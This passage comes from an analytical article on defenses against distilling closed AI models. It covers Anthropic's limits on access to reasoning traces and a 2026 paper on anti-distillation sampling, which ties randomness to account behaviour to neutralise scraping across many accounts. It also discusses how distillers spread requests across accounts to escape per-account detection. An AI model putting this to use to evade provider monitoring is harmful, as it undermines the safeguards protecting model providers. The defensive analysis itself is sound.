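Restricting access to reasoning changes the volume much more. KultureGeek describes three of Anthropic's restrictions: new API accounts can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation with its latest models, older Claude models can't read traces from newer ones, and a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5 is available only to the organization whose request produced it. If the drop of 90 to 99 percent that Anthropic reports came entirely from lower success per attempt, a distiller who needed 1,000 traces would have to make 10 to 100 times as many attempts. Each attempt would be the kind of request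 the classifier is built to recognize.

For a project that uses only visible answers, the multiplier could be one or higher. Removing the working made no difference to Jiang's coding scores, so the same number of requests was enough for coding. In math, removing it left the student worse than before training, and sending more requests for bare answers would probably not have helped. A closed model's visible answer usually includes some explanation, so most real cases fall somewhere between these two.

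*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense against projects that use many accounts. A language model picks each token partly at random, and that randomness is normally independent for every request. Under this defense, the provider derives it from the meaning of the question and the number of similar questions the account has already asked. A person with one account sees nothing unusual, because answers follow the usual probabilities and repeated questions still get independent answers. But two accounts that ask similar questions the same number of times get related answers.

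The researchers calculate how their method affects what a distiller can learn using K accounts that each make T requests. In ordinary learning theory, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks roughly as 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of their method, where all accounts receive the same series of outputs, it shrinks only as 1/√T, so the extra accounts add nothing. With 100 accounts of 200 requests each, a distiller would pay for 20,000 responses and learn from the equivalent of 200. To compensate, each account would have to send 100 times as many requests, which would make it easier to detect with the indicators that the agencies recommend.

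In theory, this is the most useful of these defenses for a monitor, because it turns a project spread over many accounts back into one with high volume per account. The full loss applies only if the accounts ask for the same things. For real questions, the effect depends on how many kinds of question the task involves, so a broad training set should suffer less than a narrow one. The defense should be strongest against projects that collect many answers to each question, such as OpenThoughts3, which collected 16. Diao and colleagues report that students trained on math and code under their method did worse on standard tests. They tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter students with a large open-weight teacher, and a provider would still have to find out whether the method works in a service with millions of customers.
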